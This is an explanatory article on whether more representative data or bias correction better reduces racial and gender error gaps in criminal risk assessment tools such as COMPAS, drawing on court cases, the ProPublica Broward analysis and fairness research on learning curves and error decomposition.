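# More Representative Data or Bias Correction in Criminal Sentencing Predictions

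## Risk scores in sentencing and the two remedies for bias

A risk assessment tool is a statistical model or checklist that scores how likely a person is to reoffend. Courts and parole boards in the United States use these scores when they set bail, sentence defendants and consider release from prison. The tools' mistakes can affect one group more than another. For example, among people who never reoffend, a tool may give high scores to a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants. A difference between two groups in a rate of wrong predictions is called an error gap.

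There are two remedies for such a gap. The first is to obtain representative data, meaning training data whose people, variables and outcomes match those of the population on which the court will use the tool. The second is bias correction, which keeps the existing data but adjusts their weights, the model's training or the finished scores until a chosen measure of fairness improves. The choice between them depends on the source of the gap, which in turn depends on how the scores are produced.

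### From a record to a score

Most tools combine court and demographic records with a questionnaire that an official goes through with the defendant. Each item gets a number and a weight, and the weighted numbers add up to a score. According to *Risk Assessment*, an overview by the criminal justice news outlet The Appeal, the developer takes a file of past cases with known outcomes, such as whether each person was rearrested within two years, and looks for the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. This step trains the model, and the recorded outcome is its label. The label is usually an arrest or a conviction, which is not the same as a crime.

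Pennsylvania publishes how its sentencing risk tool works. According to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology*, the state's sentencing commission studied 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006 and followed each for three years. It fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several variables at once. The scale uses seven factors: age, gender, the number of prior convictions, the types of prior offense, the type of the current offense, whether there is more than one current conviction, and any juvenile record. People with fewer than 5 points are rated low risk and those with 12 or more are rated high risk. About 78% fall in between. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, a person counts as a recidivist if they are rearrested in the state within three years and that arrest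 leads to a conviction.

The commission left race out of the model. It also left out county, because many commentators saw it as a proxy for race. It kept gender. When the commission tested the model without gender, the model predicted reoffending less accurately for women, who made up only 20% of the sample, and put more of them in the high-risk category. The predictions for men were just as accurate, since men made up most of the sample.

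The best-known commercial tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), from the company Northpointe, now Equivant. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2016 that the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records, and that the company keeps the exact calculation secret. But Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) does outline the method, describing the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five items: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with education and work, and history of noncompliance. Both age items have negative weights, so defendants score higher if they are younger or were first arrested younger. The score for general reoffending, which Northpointe built to predict a new misdemeanor or felony within two years, is based mainly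 on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early delinquency.

The software then converts the raw sum into a score from 1 to 10 by ranking it against a norm group, a reference sample of offenders. Northpointe drew that sample from more than 30,000 assessments made in 2004 and 2005 at prisons, jails, and parole and probation sites across the country. A score of 8 means that the person's raw score is higher than those of about 70% of the norm group. It does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* warns that the scores have only a relative meaning, so a dangerous person could score low against an unusually violent norm group. The risk levels in the federal courts' bail tool can be misread in the same way. The tool sorts defendants into five levels, and The Appeal notes that fewer than 20% of people at the highest level face a new charge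 while on release.

### Where the score enters a sentence

Developers built some of these tools for sentencing and others for bail or parole, but their uses have since spread. Pennsylvania's instrument and Virginia's Nonviolent Offender Risk Assessment are sentencing tools. Since 2002, Virginia has used its tool to identify people convicted of larceny, fraud or drug offenses who could safely receive an alternative to the prison or jail term that the guidelines recommend. For bail, many courts use the Public Safety Assessment, created by the Arnold Foundation, and the federal courts have their own Pretrial Risk Assessment. Probation and parole agencies use the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, and federal officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to set the level of supervision after release. Courts and agencies use COMPAS at almost every stage, depending on the state.

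Probation and parole departments were the first to use risk assessment tools, and judges adopted them later, according to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the leading American decision on risk scores at sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial court ordered a presentence report, which gives the judge background on a convicted person. It included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales. The report also contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether a person goes to prison. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed terms that included six years of confinement.

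The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence because the trial judge had other reasons for it. It held that a judge may consider a score when diverting low-risk people from prison, when deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and when setting the conditions of probation. The score may not be the determinative factor or set the severity of the sentence. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, since a finding that a man cannot be supervised safely in the community largely decides that he will go to prison.

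The court also ordered that every presentence report with a COMPAS score carry four written cautions. One concerns the secrecy of the method, and another concerns studies that had found higher scores for minority defendants. The other two are about representative data. One is that COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. The other is that tools need constant monitoring and re-norming as populations change.

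Pennsylvania's judges see much less. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, the form for a low-risk or a high-risk person carries the same note, "Additional Information Recommended", and no risk category. The judge can then order a fuller report. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (2025) traces how the commission arrived at this design after a decade of work and several public hearings. The commission expressly disavows any use of the instrument to increase punishment. A mistaken high score can therefore weigh against probation in Wisconsin, while its direct effect in Pennsylvania is a recommendation to find out more.

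### The dispute over Broward County

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published by ProPublica in May 2016, tested the tool on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the evidence concerns bail, although The Appeal describes it as a case about sentencing. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found wrong matches in 3.75%. They then compared errors for 7,214 defendants, counting any medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction of rearrest.

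Four measures describe the result. The base rate is the share of a group that has the recorded outcome, here a new arrest within two years. The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but got a high-risk score. The false negative rate is the share of people who do reoffend but got a low-risk score. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of high-risk scores that prove right. The counts that ProPublica published give these figures:

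| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the file | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| PPV | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two middle rows. Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as similar white defendants to have received a higher-risk score, and white defendants who were rearrested were far more likely than Black defendants who were rearrested to have been rated low risk. The disparity in wrongful high-risk ratings remained when the reporters used a stricter cut-off and counted only scores of 8 and above, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

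Northpointe replied that a high score was about equally predictive for both races, because Black and white defendants with high scores were rearrested at about the same rate. The reporters' own figures support this. If anything, a high score was slightly more often correct for Black defendants.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica made a processing mistake when building its two-year datasets, so the base rates in the table, which come from that data, may not be the county's true rates.

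Black defendants are the larger group in the top row, at 51% of the 7,214 defendants against 34% for white defendants. This matters for the choice of remedy because a disadvantaged group can be well represented in the data and still face an error gap. Northpointe built and normed COMPAS on data other than the Broward file, so these counts don't show how many Black people were in the data used to set the tool's original weights. But a developer who trained a new model on the Broward file would start with a Black majority and would still have to deal with two groups whose recorded rearrest rates differ by twelve percentage points.

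### Why equal predictive value and equal error rates conflict

Northpointe's defense relies on equal PPV, a property close to calibration. A tool is calibrated if, in every group, about 30% of people given a 30% risk have the outcome, and likewise for every other level of risk. Calibration appeals to judges because they can interpret a score the same way for every defendant. PPV is a cruder measure because it groups together everyone above the cut-off. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot have both equal PPV and equal error rates, though both seem like minimum requirements for a fair tool.

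The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) with an identity that follows from the definitions alone. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Suppose the tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, it must flag 500 people in total. The other 200 are among the 500 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second group the base rate is 40%. The tool flags 240 of the 400 who reoffend and 160 of the 600 who do not, a false positive rate of about 27%. The false positive rates differ even if the tool treats a given record identically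 in both groups.

Broward's figures follow the same pattern. If Black defendants had the white base rate but kept their own PPV and false negative rate, the formula would put their false positive rate at about 27% instead of 45%, closing most of the gap with the white rate of 23%.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general result that does not depend on a cut-off score. They set three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

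Simple algebra shows why. If a tool is calibrated, the average score in a group equals the group's base rate, p. Let x be the average score of those who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Then (1−p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1−p) × (1−y). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can meet all three conditions even approximately only where base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result holds for any method of assigning risk, including a judge's unaided estimate.

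The formula also shows what each remedy can do. If better information raised the PPV to 80% in both imaginary groups and the false negative rate stayed at 40%, their false positive rates would fall to 15% and 10%, and the gap between them would shrink from 13 points to 5. A correction that only redistributes errors can equalize one error rate only by making another measure worse. To lower the first group's false positive rate from 40% to the second group's 27% at the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 60% of the first group's reoffenders instead of 40%.

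Data collection can improve a risk model in three ways. Adding cases makes the model's weights more precise, which matters most for a group with few people in the data. Adding variables can separate people who look the same in the current data but behave differently. Recording outcomes more accurately replaces labels that are wrong more often for one group than for another, and can change the measured base rates.

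Developers can likewise correct bias at three points. Before training, they can reweight the cases so that some groups or outcomes count more than others. During training, they can add a penalty for unequal errors to the quantity the model minimizes. After training, they can adjust the finished scores or set a different cut-off for each group.

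## The argument for collecting data before correcting the model

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), the computer scientists Chen, Johansson and Sontag argue for trying data collection first. They reason that accuracy is a bad thing to give up in medicine and criminal justice, where any extra error can do serious harm. Many bias corrections reduce accuracy because they equalize two groups by making predictions worse for one of them, in some cases by randomizing the predictions for individual people. Yet part of an error gap often exists only because the developer had too few cases or never measured a variable that matters. Collecting that data would shrink that part of the gap and also make the predictions more accurate. They conclude that developers should find out where a gap comes from before correcting it, and that they can often make predictions fairer by collecting data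 instead of giving up accuracy.

### What corrections do to predictions

The claim that corrections make predictions worse for someone has good support. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this effect "leveling down" and illustrate it with an imaginary screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The hospital could start by moving some of the Black patients with the least certain low-risk ratings to high risk. That leads to some needless scans but catches more cancers. At some point, further changes of this kind reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk, which helps no Black patient and leaves more white patients with an undiagnosed cancer.

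Standard bias-correction methods tend to narrow the gap between groups by improving results for the worse-off group and worsening them for the better-off group. Most fairness measures require an error rate or similar figure to match across groups but don't specify its level, and the way to make it match that loses the least accuracy is to flip the least certain predictions in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial examples from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data, and both changes contributed to the narrower gap each time. In a sentencing tool, worsening results for the better-off group would mean giving high scores to more white defendants who would never reoffend, which would narrow the gap in false positive rates without lowering any Black defendant's score.

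Randomized corrections raise a further objection, and the clearest account of it comes from the inventors of one such method. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, wanted to equalize one error rate between two groups while keeping the scores calibrated. They assumed that nobody could improve the predictions for the worse-served group, so the other group's predictions had to get worse. Their method picks people from the better-served group at random, ignores their records and gives them the group's average risk. To equalize the average score of people who do not reoffend, the share of people it must pick is

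α = (c₁ − c₂) / (μ₂ − c₂)

where c₁ is that average score in the worse-served group, c₂ is the same average in the better-served group, and μ₂ is the better-served group's base rate. Suppose the averages are 30% and 20% and the base rate is 40%. Then α is one half. A man with a clean record and a man with ten convictions would each have an even chance of getting a score of 40%.

Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated method can equalize the rate with fewer errors than theirs, but they objected that it makes predictions strictly worse for one group and chooses at random who is harmed. They added that most practitioners would object to such random choices in criminal justice or health care. The method also failed on COMPAS scores. Black defendants who did not reoffend had such high scores that the tool would have had to perform worse for white defendants than if it had given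 each of them the group average. A year before the MIT paper, Pleiss and colleagues outlined the data-first argument, concluding that the most meaningful change would be to improve predictions for Black defendants through more data or more informative variables.

Other randomized methods give up calibration. They use two cut-offs for each group and a lottery with fixed odds for everyone who scores between them. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) worked out the effect on loan applicants. In their example, a white applicant with a credit score of 25 and another with 49.5 both have a 50% chance of approval, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being almost exactly as risky as the one with 25. Some Black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant has.

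Small and colleagues also propose replacing the fixed odds with odds that rise smoothly with the score. In tests on credit data and COMPAS data, this kept the groups' error rates equal without losing accuracy. The change removes the sudden jumps, but decisions still involve chance, so two people with the same score can get different results.

Chen and colleagues call randomized correction ethically unjustifiable for clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. The objection seems at least as strong at sentencing, where a defendant can expect a reason for the sentence that relates to the case. But it applies only to corrections that use randomness. A developer who reweights the training cases or sets a different fixed cut-off for each group treats people alike if they have the same record and are in the same group. Those corrections raise other problems, including lower accuracy, though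 researchers dispute how much lower.

### Where an error gap comes from

To separate the part of a gap that data can fix from the part that it can't, Chen and colleagues split each group's expected error into three components. Write Γ for the gap between groups 0 and 1:

Γ = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

N is noise, or irreducible error. Two men may have the same age, convictions and juvenile record, yet one reoffends and the other does not. A model with only those variables must give both men the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them. Collecting more cases with the same variables does not help. The developer has to measure something else that distinguishes the men, such as drug treatment or stable housing. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness (2019)* supports this with a theoretical result that if a lender's predictions are calibrated, more information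 always improves the rule for choosing borrowers.

B is model bias, the error that comes from using a model of the wrong form. It would remain even if the developer averaged the model over many training samples, and it is unrelated to prejudice. For example, a scale that adds the same number of points for every prior conviction might fit one group well and another badly. The remedy is a more flexible model. A developer could also build a separate model for each group, but when the MIT researchers tried this in preliminary tests, errors rose in both groups because each model was trained on fewer cases.

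V is variance, the error that comes from chance in which past cases were sampled. Training on a different sample would give the model somewhat different weights and change the predictions for some defendants. Variance is usually largest for a group with few cases, and collecting more cases from that group reduces it. A simpler model can also reduce it, at the risk of more model bias.

Variance can be very large in recidivism data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on random resamples of the COMPAS dataset and compared their predictions for the same people. For nearly a quarter of those people, the models split about evenly, so the prediction depended on which resample the developer used, even without any correction. This is a reason to collect more cases whether or not doing so closes the gap.

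The same experiment gives less reason to expect that more data would narrow the gap in error rates. The predictions were about equally unstable for white and non-white people, which suggests that V₀ − V₁ is small in these data. Cooper and colleagues also found that individual models could have very different error rates for the two groups, so a gap measured on one model may be partly due to chance. Averaged over many logistic regression models, the false positive rate was 14.7% for non-white people and 12.6% for white people. This does not refute ProPublica's findings, which were based on the actual COMPAS scores.

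An imaginary example shows how the components combine. Take squared error, which is the square of the difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose the figures for two groups are:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Model bias | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total error | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

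Unlimited cases would remove the variance and shrink the gap from 0.08 to 0.05. The rest would remain until someone measured new variables. (For yes-or-no predictions the sum is a little more complicated, because variance can reduce error where the typical model is wrong.)

The differences can also offset each other. If the two variance figures were swapped, the gap would be only 0.02, and collecting unlimited cases would widen it to 0.05 even though predictions improved for both groups. A developer who tracked only the gap would think that collecting data had made things worse.

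Chen and colleagues apply the same formula to corrections. They argue that constraining a model or adjusting its scores effectively adds model bias for one group, while randomization works like added variance. This leads to their Proposition 1, which states that if irreducible error differs between two groups, no model can close the gap between them without new information or added error.

If a model has a gap of zero, the three differences in the formula sum to zero. If the noise terms differ by 0.05, the differences in model bias and variance must then add up to 0.05 in the opposite direction, so at least one group's predictions contain some model bias or variance. The best possible model has neither, so a model with equal errors is worse than it for at least one group. Choosing another model doesn't change this, because the noise depends on which variables the developer measured.

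Proposition 1 matters more for overall error than for the false positive rate. A court can lower one group's false positive rate by raising that group's cut-off and accepting more false negatives. Under the formula, this adds model bias because the new cut-off causes more errors in total, but the people who are no longer wrongly scored as high risk are better off. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) leaves false positive and false negative rates out of its analysis because developers can easily trade one for the other. The dispute over risk scores in court is largely about that trade-off, which the proposition does not settle.

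Petersen and colleagues conclude that having too few cases from a group can increase model bias and variance but never affects irreducible error, so even a perfectly representative sample can leave a gap in accuracy between groups. They cite a study of chest X-rays in which models trained only on women still diagnosed some diseases less accurately in women than in men, possibly because breast tissue obscures part of the image.

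### The three experiments

Chen and colleagues tested their argument without collecting new data. They took existing datasets on income, deaths in intensive care and book reviews, trained models on random subsets of increasing size, and measured how the errors changed.

The income data come from a census and cover 32,561 people, a third of them women. The researchers used a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, leaving gender out of the variables. With the full dataset, the model missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men, although the margins of error overlap. It also wrongly predicted that 11% of lower-paid men earned more than $50,000, compared with 3% of lower-paid women.

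As the number of training cases rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the gap in false negative rates fell by 40%. This is the paper's strongest evidence that correcting a model built on a small sample may be premature. The researchers then fitted curves to the errors and estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 0.04 in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates. With the full dataset, the gaps were already down to 0.06 and 0.08, so more cases of the same kind would remove perhaps a third of the remaining gap in false negatives and almost none of the gap in false positives, which are the wrongful high-risk scores.

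Noise may explain what was left. Comparing each person with the most similar people in the data gave an estimated irreducible error of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another method gave ranges that overlapped. The researchers also looked for types of people whose errors differed most by gender. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54% and 46%. The researchers suggested dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, since the existing variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women.

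The intensive care data cover 25,879 adult patients at a Boston hospital. The model predicted which patients would die in the hospital from the notes that staff wrote in the first 48 hours. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only about 3% of the data and white patients made up about 71%. Patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other" had the highest error. Differences in death rates do not explain this pattern, because Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but had very different errors. False positive and false negative rates, taken separately, differed much less between the groups.

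Adding more cases reduced the error for every ethnic group and narrowed some of the differences between groups, though the errors seemed to be approaching a minimum. The largest differences appeared when the researchers sorted the notes by medical topic. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 0.12 for Hispanic patients to 0.30 for the "other" group, and among cardiac patients it ranged from about 0.05 to 0.20. For cancer patients, the researchers estimated that more cases would not help and recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller patient histories instead.

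The book review data consist of 13,244 reviews from the website Goodreads, and the task was to predict the rating from the text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Adding reviews in the same proportions reduced both errors, but the gap persisted. Using more words from each review as variables did not reduce the gap either. The fitted curves suggested almost no difference in noise between the two groups, so the most likely cause was the shortage of reviews of books by women.

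Chen and colleagues then held the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and raised the number for books by women from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women fell well below the error for men. They infer that targeted sampling might eliminate the gap. The result shows that the mix of cases can drive a gap. However, the researchers balanced the groups by discarding most of the reviews of books by men, and they used a different type of model from the one that produced the original figures. They did not show that adding reviews of books by women could close the gap while keeping all the reviews of books by men.

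Extra cases clearly improved accuracy in all three datasets, but their effect on the gaps varied. The gap in the income data shrank and then partly stalled, the gap among cancer patients needed new variables, and the change in the book review gap depended on which group the extra cases came from. These results support the advice to diagnose a gap before correcting it more than they support the paper's broader claim that additional samples are "often sufficient to improve fairness."

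### How far the argument applies to sentencing

Chen and colleagues mention recidivism and criminal justice several times, but none of their experiments uses criminal justice data. They also exclude historical bias in the labels from the paper's scope. This is a large omission for a court, because the label in a sentencing tool is an arrest or a conviction. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, adding cases will improve the model's predictions of arrests without making it a fairer measure of crime. The decomposition would not reveal the problem, because the test data would contain the same error.

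The argument also assumes that extra cases come from the same distribution as the first ones, that is, from the same kind of people in the same circumstances. A hospital can often manage this by paying experts to label more of its own records. A small county that needs more cases from a minority group may have to use cases from other counties or earlier years, where policing and charging practices were different. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024), which shares an author with the MIT paper, points out that the earlier claims hold only for data from a single distribution. In later tests with data from other sources, adding another hospital's records sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and *When More is Less* (2023) reports that accuracy for the worst-served group fell in 43% of cases.

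Better data do not remove the conflict between equal predictive value and equal error rates either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that whoever builds the tool must still choose which kind of fairness to satisfy and how much to give up for it. They say the benefits of investing in data often outweigh the costs in high-stakes settings, but they estimate neither. One drawback is the delay, since a new study like Pennsylvania's would need three years of follow-up and courts would go on sentencing people in the meantime. If they kept using the tool, its existing error gap would affect all those defendants, so a plan to collect better data does not justify leaving a harmful tool uncorrected during the study.

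The decomposition is also hard to measure. A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data, as Cooper and colleagues did. Irreducible error is much harder to separate from model bias when there are many variables, and no method is guaranteed to find it without further assumptions about the data. In practice, much of the evidence has to come from how each group's errors change as the number of cases grows.

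## Finding out whether too little data causes the gap

A gap in a particular tool may come from too few cases, missing variables or a badly fitting model. A developer can find out which in four steps. The developer first checks that the test data can show a gap at all, then plots how each group's error falls as the training data grow, works out how much of the gap more cases would remove, and looks for the kinds of defendants with the largest gap. The last three steps come from Chen and colleagues, who based them on their split of error into noise, model bias and variance.

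### Checking that the test data can show a gap

Test data are cases that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to measure errors. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, the developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1−p) / e²

people. For a false positive rate of 30% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323. All of them must be non-reoffenders from the same group. If half the group reoffends, the developer has to follow about 650 people, and then do the same for every other group. With only 40 non-reoffenders the margin is 14 points either way.

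To test whether a gap between two groups could be due to chance, the developer divides it by its standard error:

z = (FPR₁ − FPR₂) / √(FPR₁(1−FPR₁)/m₁ + FPR₂(1−FPR₂)/m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of non-reoffenders in the two groups. If there is no real gap, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. ProPublica's counts for Broward County give a z of about 13, so chance in which defendants entered the file cannot explain the gap between 45% and 23%. In a county with the same two rates but a fiftieth as many defendants, z would be about 1.9, and we could not rule out chance.

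Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, turn this around to plan a test in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size τ, the developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁²/s + σ₂²/(1−s)) / τ²

people in total, where s is the share of them from group 1. For the false positive rate, each group's σ² is FPR(1−FPR) divided by the share of the group that does not reoffend. Suppose the false positive rates are 30% and 20% and the base rates 50% and 40%. With equal numbers from each group, the test takes about 1,080 people. A random sample in which the second group makes up a tenth would take about 2,460. For a gap of 5 points instead of 10, even equal groups would require about 4,600. The most efficient division makes each group's share proportional to its σ, but in the first example that saves only about 14 people.

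These formulas are unreliable for very small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of this kind only when every count in the comparison is at least 30, and a Bayesian test otherwise. The paper also calculates the smallest group in which a disparity could count as evidence. If 90% of the population gets an unfavorable prediction, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavorable predictions, before the test can show that the model disadvantages them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports that a test detected a planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a group "unresolved" when the test finds no gap, because failing to detect a gap among a handful of people is not evidence that the tool treats them fairly.

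Many published gaps may be too uncertain to act on. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, reviewed 38 audits of standard datasets. Using a rule based only on the size of the gap, they recommended a correction in 32 of them. When they also considered the margin of error and the number of people in the smaller group, they recommended a correction in 8 and moved 20 to "collect data". In their simulations, the fuller rule produced far fewer false alarms and missed fewer real gaps, but it delayed action too long when real gaps were very rare. The additional data would be for measuring the gap. A developer might need 1,000 more test cases to establish that a gap exists and then find that more training cases do not close it.

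Tests of this kind cannot detect bias in the labels if the test data are drawn at random from the same file as the training data. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) recommend giving testing priority over training when carefully checked records on a disadvantaged group are scarce, partly because adding such records to the training data often changed little in their experiments.

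### Fitting a learning curve for each group

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training cases. The developer trains the model on random subsets of, say, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 cases and measures each group's error on cases outside the subset. Any one subset may be unusual, so Chen and colleagues averaged the results of 50 trials and always held out at least a fifth of the data for testing. For each group, the developer then fits the curve

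error = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training cases from that group. The first term is the error that more cases would remove: α sets its size and β sets how quickly it shrinks. With β at 0.5, four times as many cases halve it. The second term, δ, is the floor that the error approaches as n grows. If the dispute is about wrongful high-risk scores, the developer should fit the curve to the false positive rate, because the gap in overall error may behave differently.

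*The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of earlier studies, finds that this formula often fits well, although a few studies provide strong evidence against it in certain settings. *Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* (2020) found an excellent fit for logistic regression, the method behind Pennsylvania's tool, within the range of the data, but left open whether the curve could predict errors beyond that range. The formula does not describe curves where error rises with more data or falls unevenly, and *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, shows that these are more common than researchers had thought. A developer should therefore look at the plotted points before trusting the fitted numbers.

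### Reading the curves

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5 for two groups. Group A has 10,000 cases and a floor of 0.20, so its error is 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. Group B has only 400 cases, so its first term is 0.05. B's total error, and its gap with A, depend on its floor:

| Cases from B | B's error if δ = 0.20 | Gap | B's error if δ = 0.24 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 2,500 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
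| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

If both floors are 0.20, the shortage of cases explains the whole gap, and raising B to 2,500 cases cuts the gap from 0.04 to 0.01. If B's floor is 0.24, the gap is 0.08 and the shortage explains only half of it. Raising B to 10,000 cases would still leave a gap of 0.04, and unlimited cases from B would leave 0.03.

More cases can reduce a gap in the first term, but a gap in δ requires new variables, a better model or a closer look at the label, and the curve alone does not show which. The simplest check is to fit a more flexible model to the same cases. If B's floor drops, the form of the old model was part of the problem; if not, new variables may help. New variables are expensive to collect, so Chen and colleagues advise estimating their value before gathering a large sample. For a sentencing tool, that could mean recording drug treatment for a few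 hundred defendants before asking every court in the state to do so.

A biased label can produce a smooth curve. Suppose 40% of each group reoffends, but the police record 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 36% and 24%. If the best the model can do is predict each person's recorded group rate, its squared error settles at 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23 for the first group and 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.18 for the second. δ therefore differs by 0.05 between the groups, even though they reoffend at the same rate. Adding a variable for how heavily the police patrol each neighborhood might lower δ for both groups, but only by making the model better at predicting who gets caught rather than who reoffends.

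The floor is also hard to estimate from a small sample. A curve with α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.20 and a curve with α = 0.577, β = 0.2925 and δ = 0.15 differ by less than 0.002 between 100 and 400 cases, which is too little to detect with a test set of ordinary size. Yet their floors differ by 0.05, more than the difference between the two diagnoses in the table. The developer most needs to know the floor for group B, but with only 400 cases, that estimate is also the least reliable. Chen and colleagues had this problem with artificial data for which they knew the true noise, and they warn that the first term tends to dominate at practical sample sizes. Their estimates of the gaps that would remain with unlimited income data are uncertain for the same reason.

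The developer can avoid the extrapolation by training the model on 400 cases from each group and measuring both errors again. In the example, A's error would rise to 0.25. If B's error is also 0.25, the shortage of cases explains the original gap. If B's error is 0.29, either something else is wrong or B needs more cases than A to reach the same accuracy. B's error may also rise in this test, because a shared model learns about B partly from A's cases.

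### Finding where the gap is largest

When the floors differ, the developer needs some idea of which variable to add, and can look for clusters of people with unusually large gaps. Chen and colleagues identified managers and cancer patients this way. They split the income data at the average of each variable and used a program to sort the hospital notes into 50 topics. A sentencing tool's developer could use offense types, age bands or numbers of prior convictions. If the gap is three times as large among people convicted of drug offenses as among everyone else, information about drug treatment is a more promising addition than information about housing.

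Fixed age bands can hide a problem that begins partway through a band. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids them by adapting a method for testing whether exam questions are fair. It sorts the test cases by age, subtracts the average prediction error from each case's error, and adds up the results from youngest to oldest. If the model works equally well at every age, the running total stays near zero. If the model overestimates the risk of everyone under 23, the total rises until 23 and then falls back. When the peak is too high to be due to chance, the program splits the cases at that age and tests each group again.

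FairTree also reports whether a model's predictions for a subgroup are consistently too high or too low, which Debelak calls bias, or more scattered, which he calls variance. These terms have different meanings in Chen and colleagues' formula. Errors in predicting a yes-or-no outcome scatter most when the true risk is near 50%, even for the best possible model, so high variance in FairTree's sense does not mean that more cases would help.

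A search through many clusters will also turn up some gaps by chance. At the usual 5% level, a developer who tests 50 clusters with no real gaps can expect two or three false alarms. The hospital data had only 832 Hispanic patients spread over 50 topics, so some of the differences between topics may be due to chance. The developer should confirm any finding on new test cases before paying to collect a variable.

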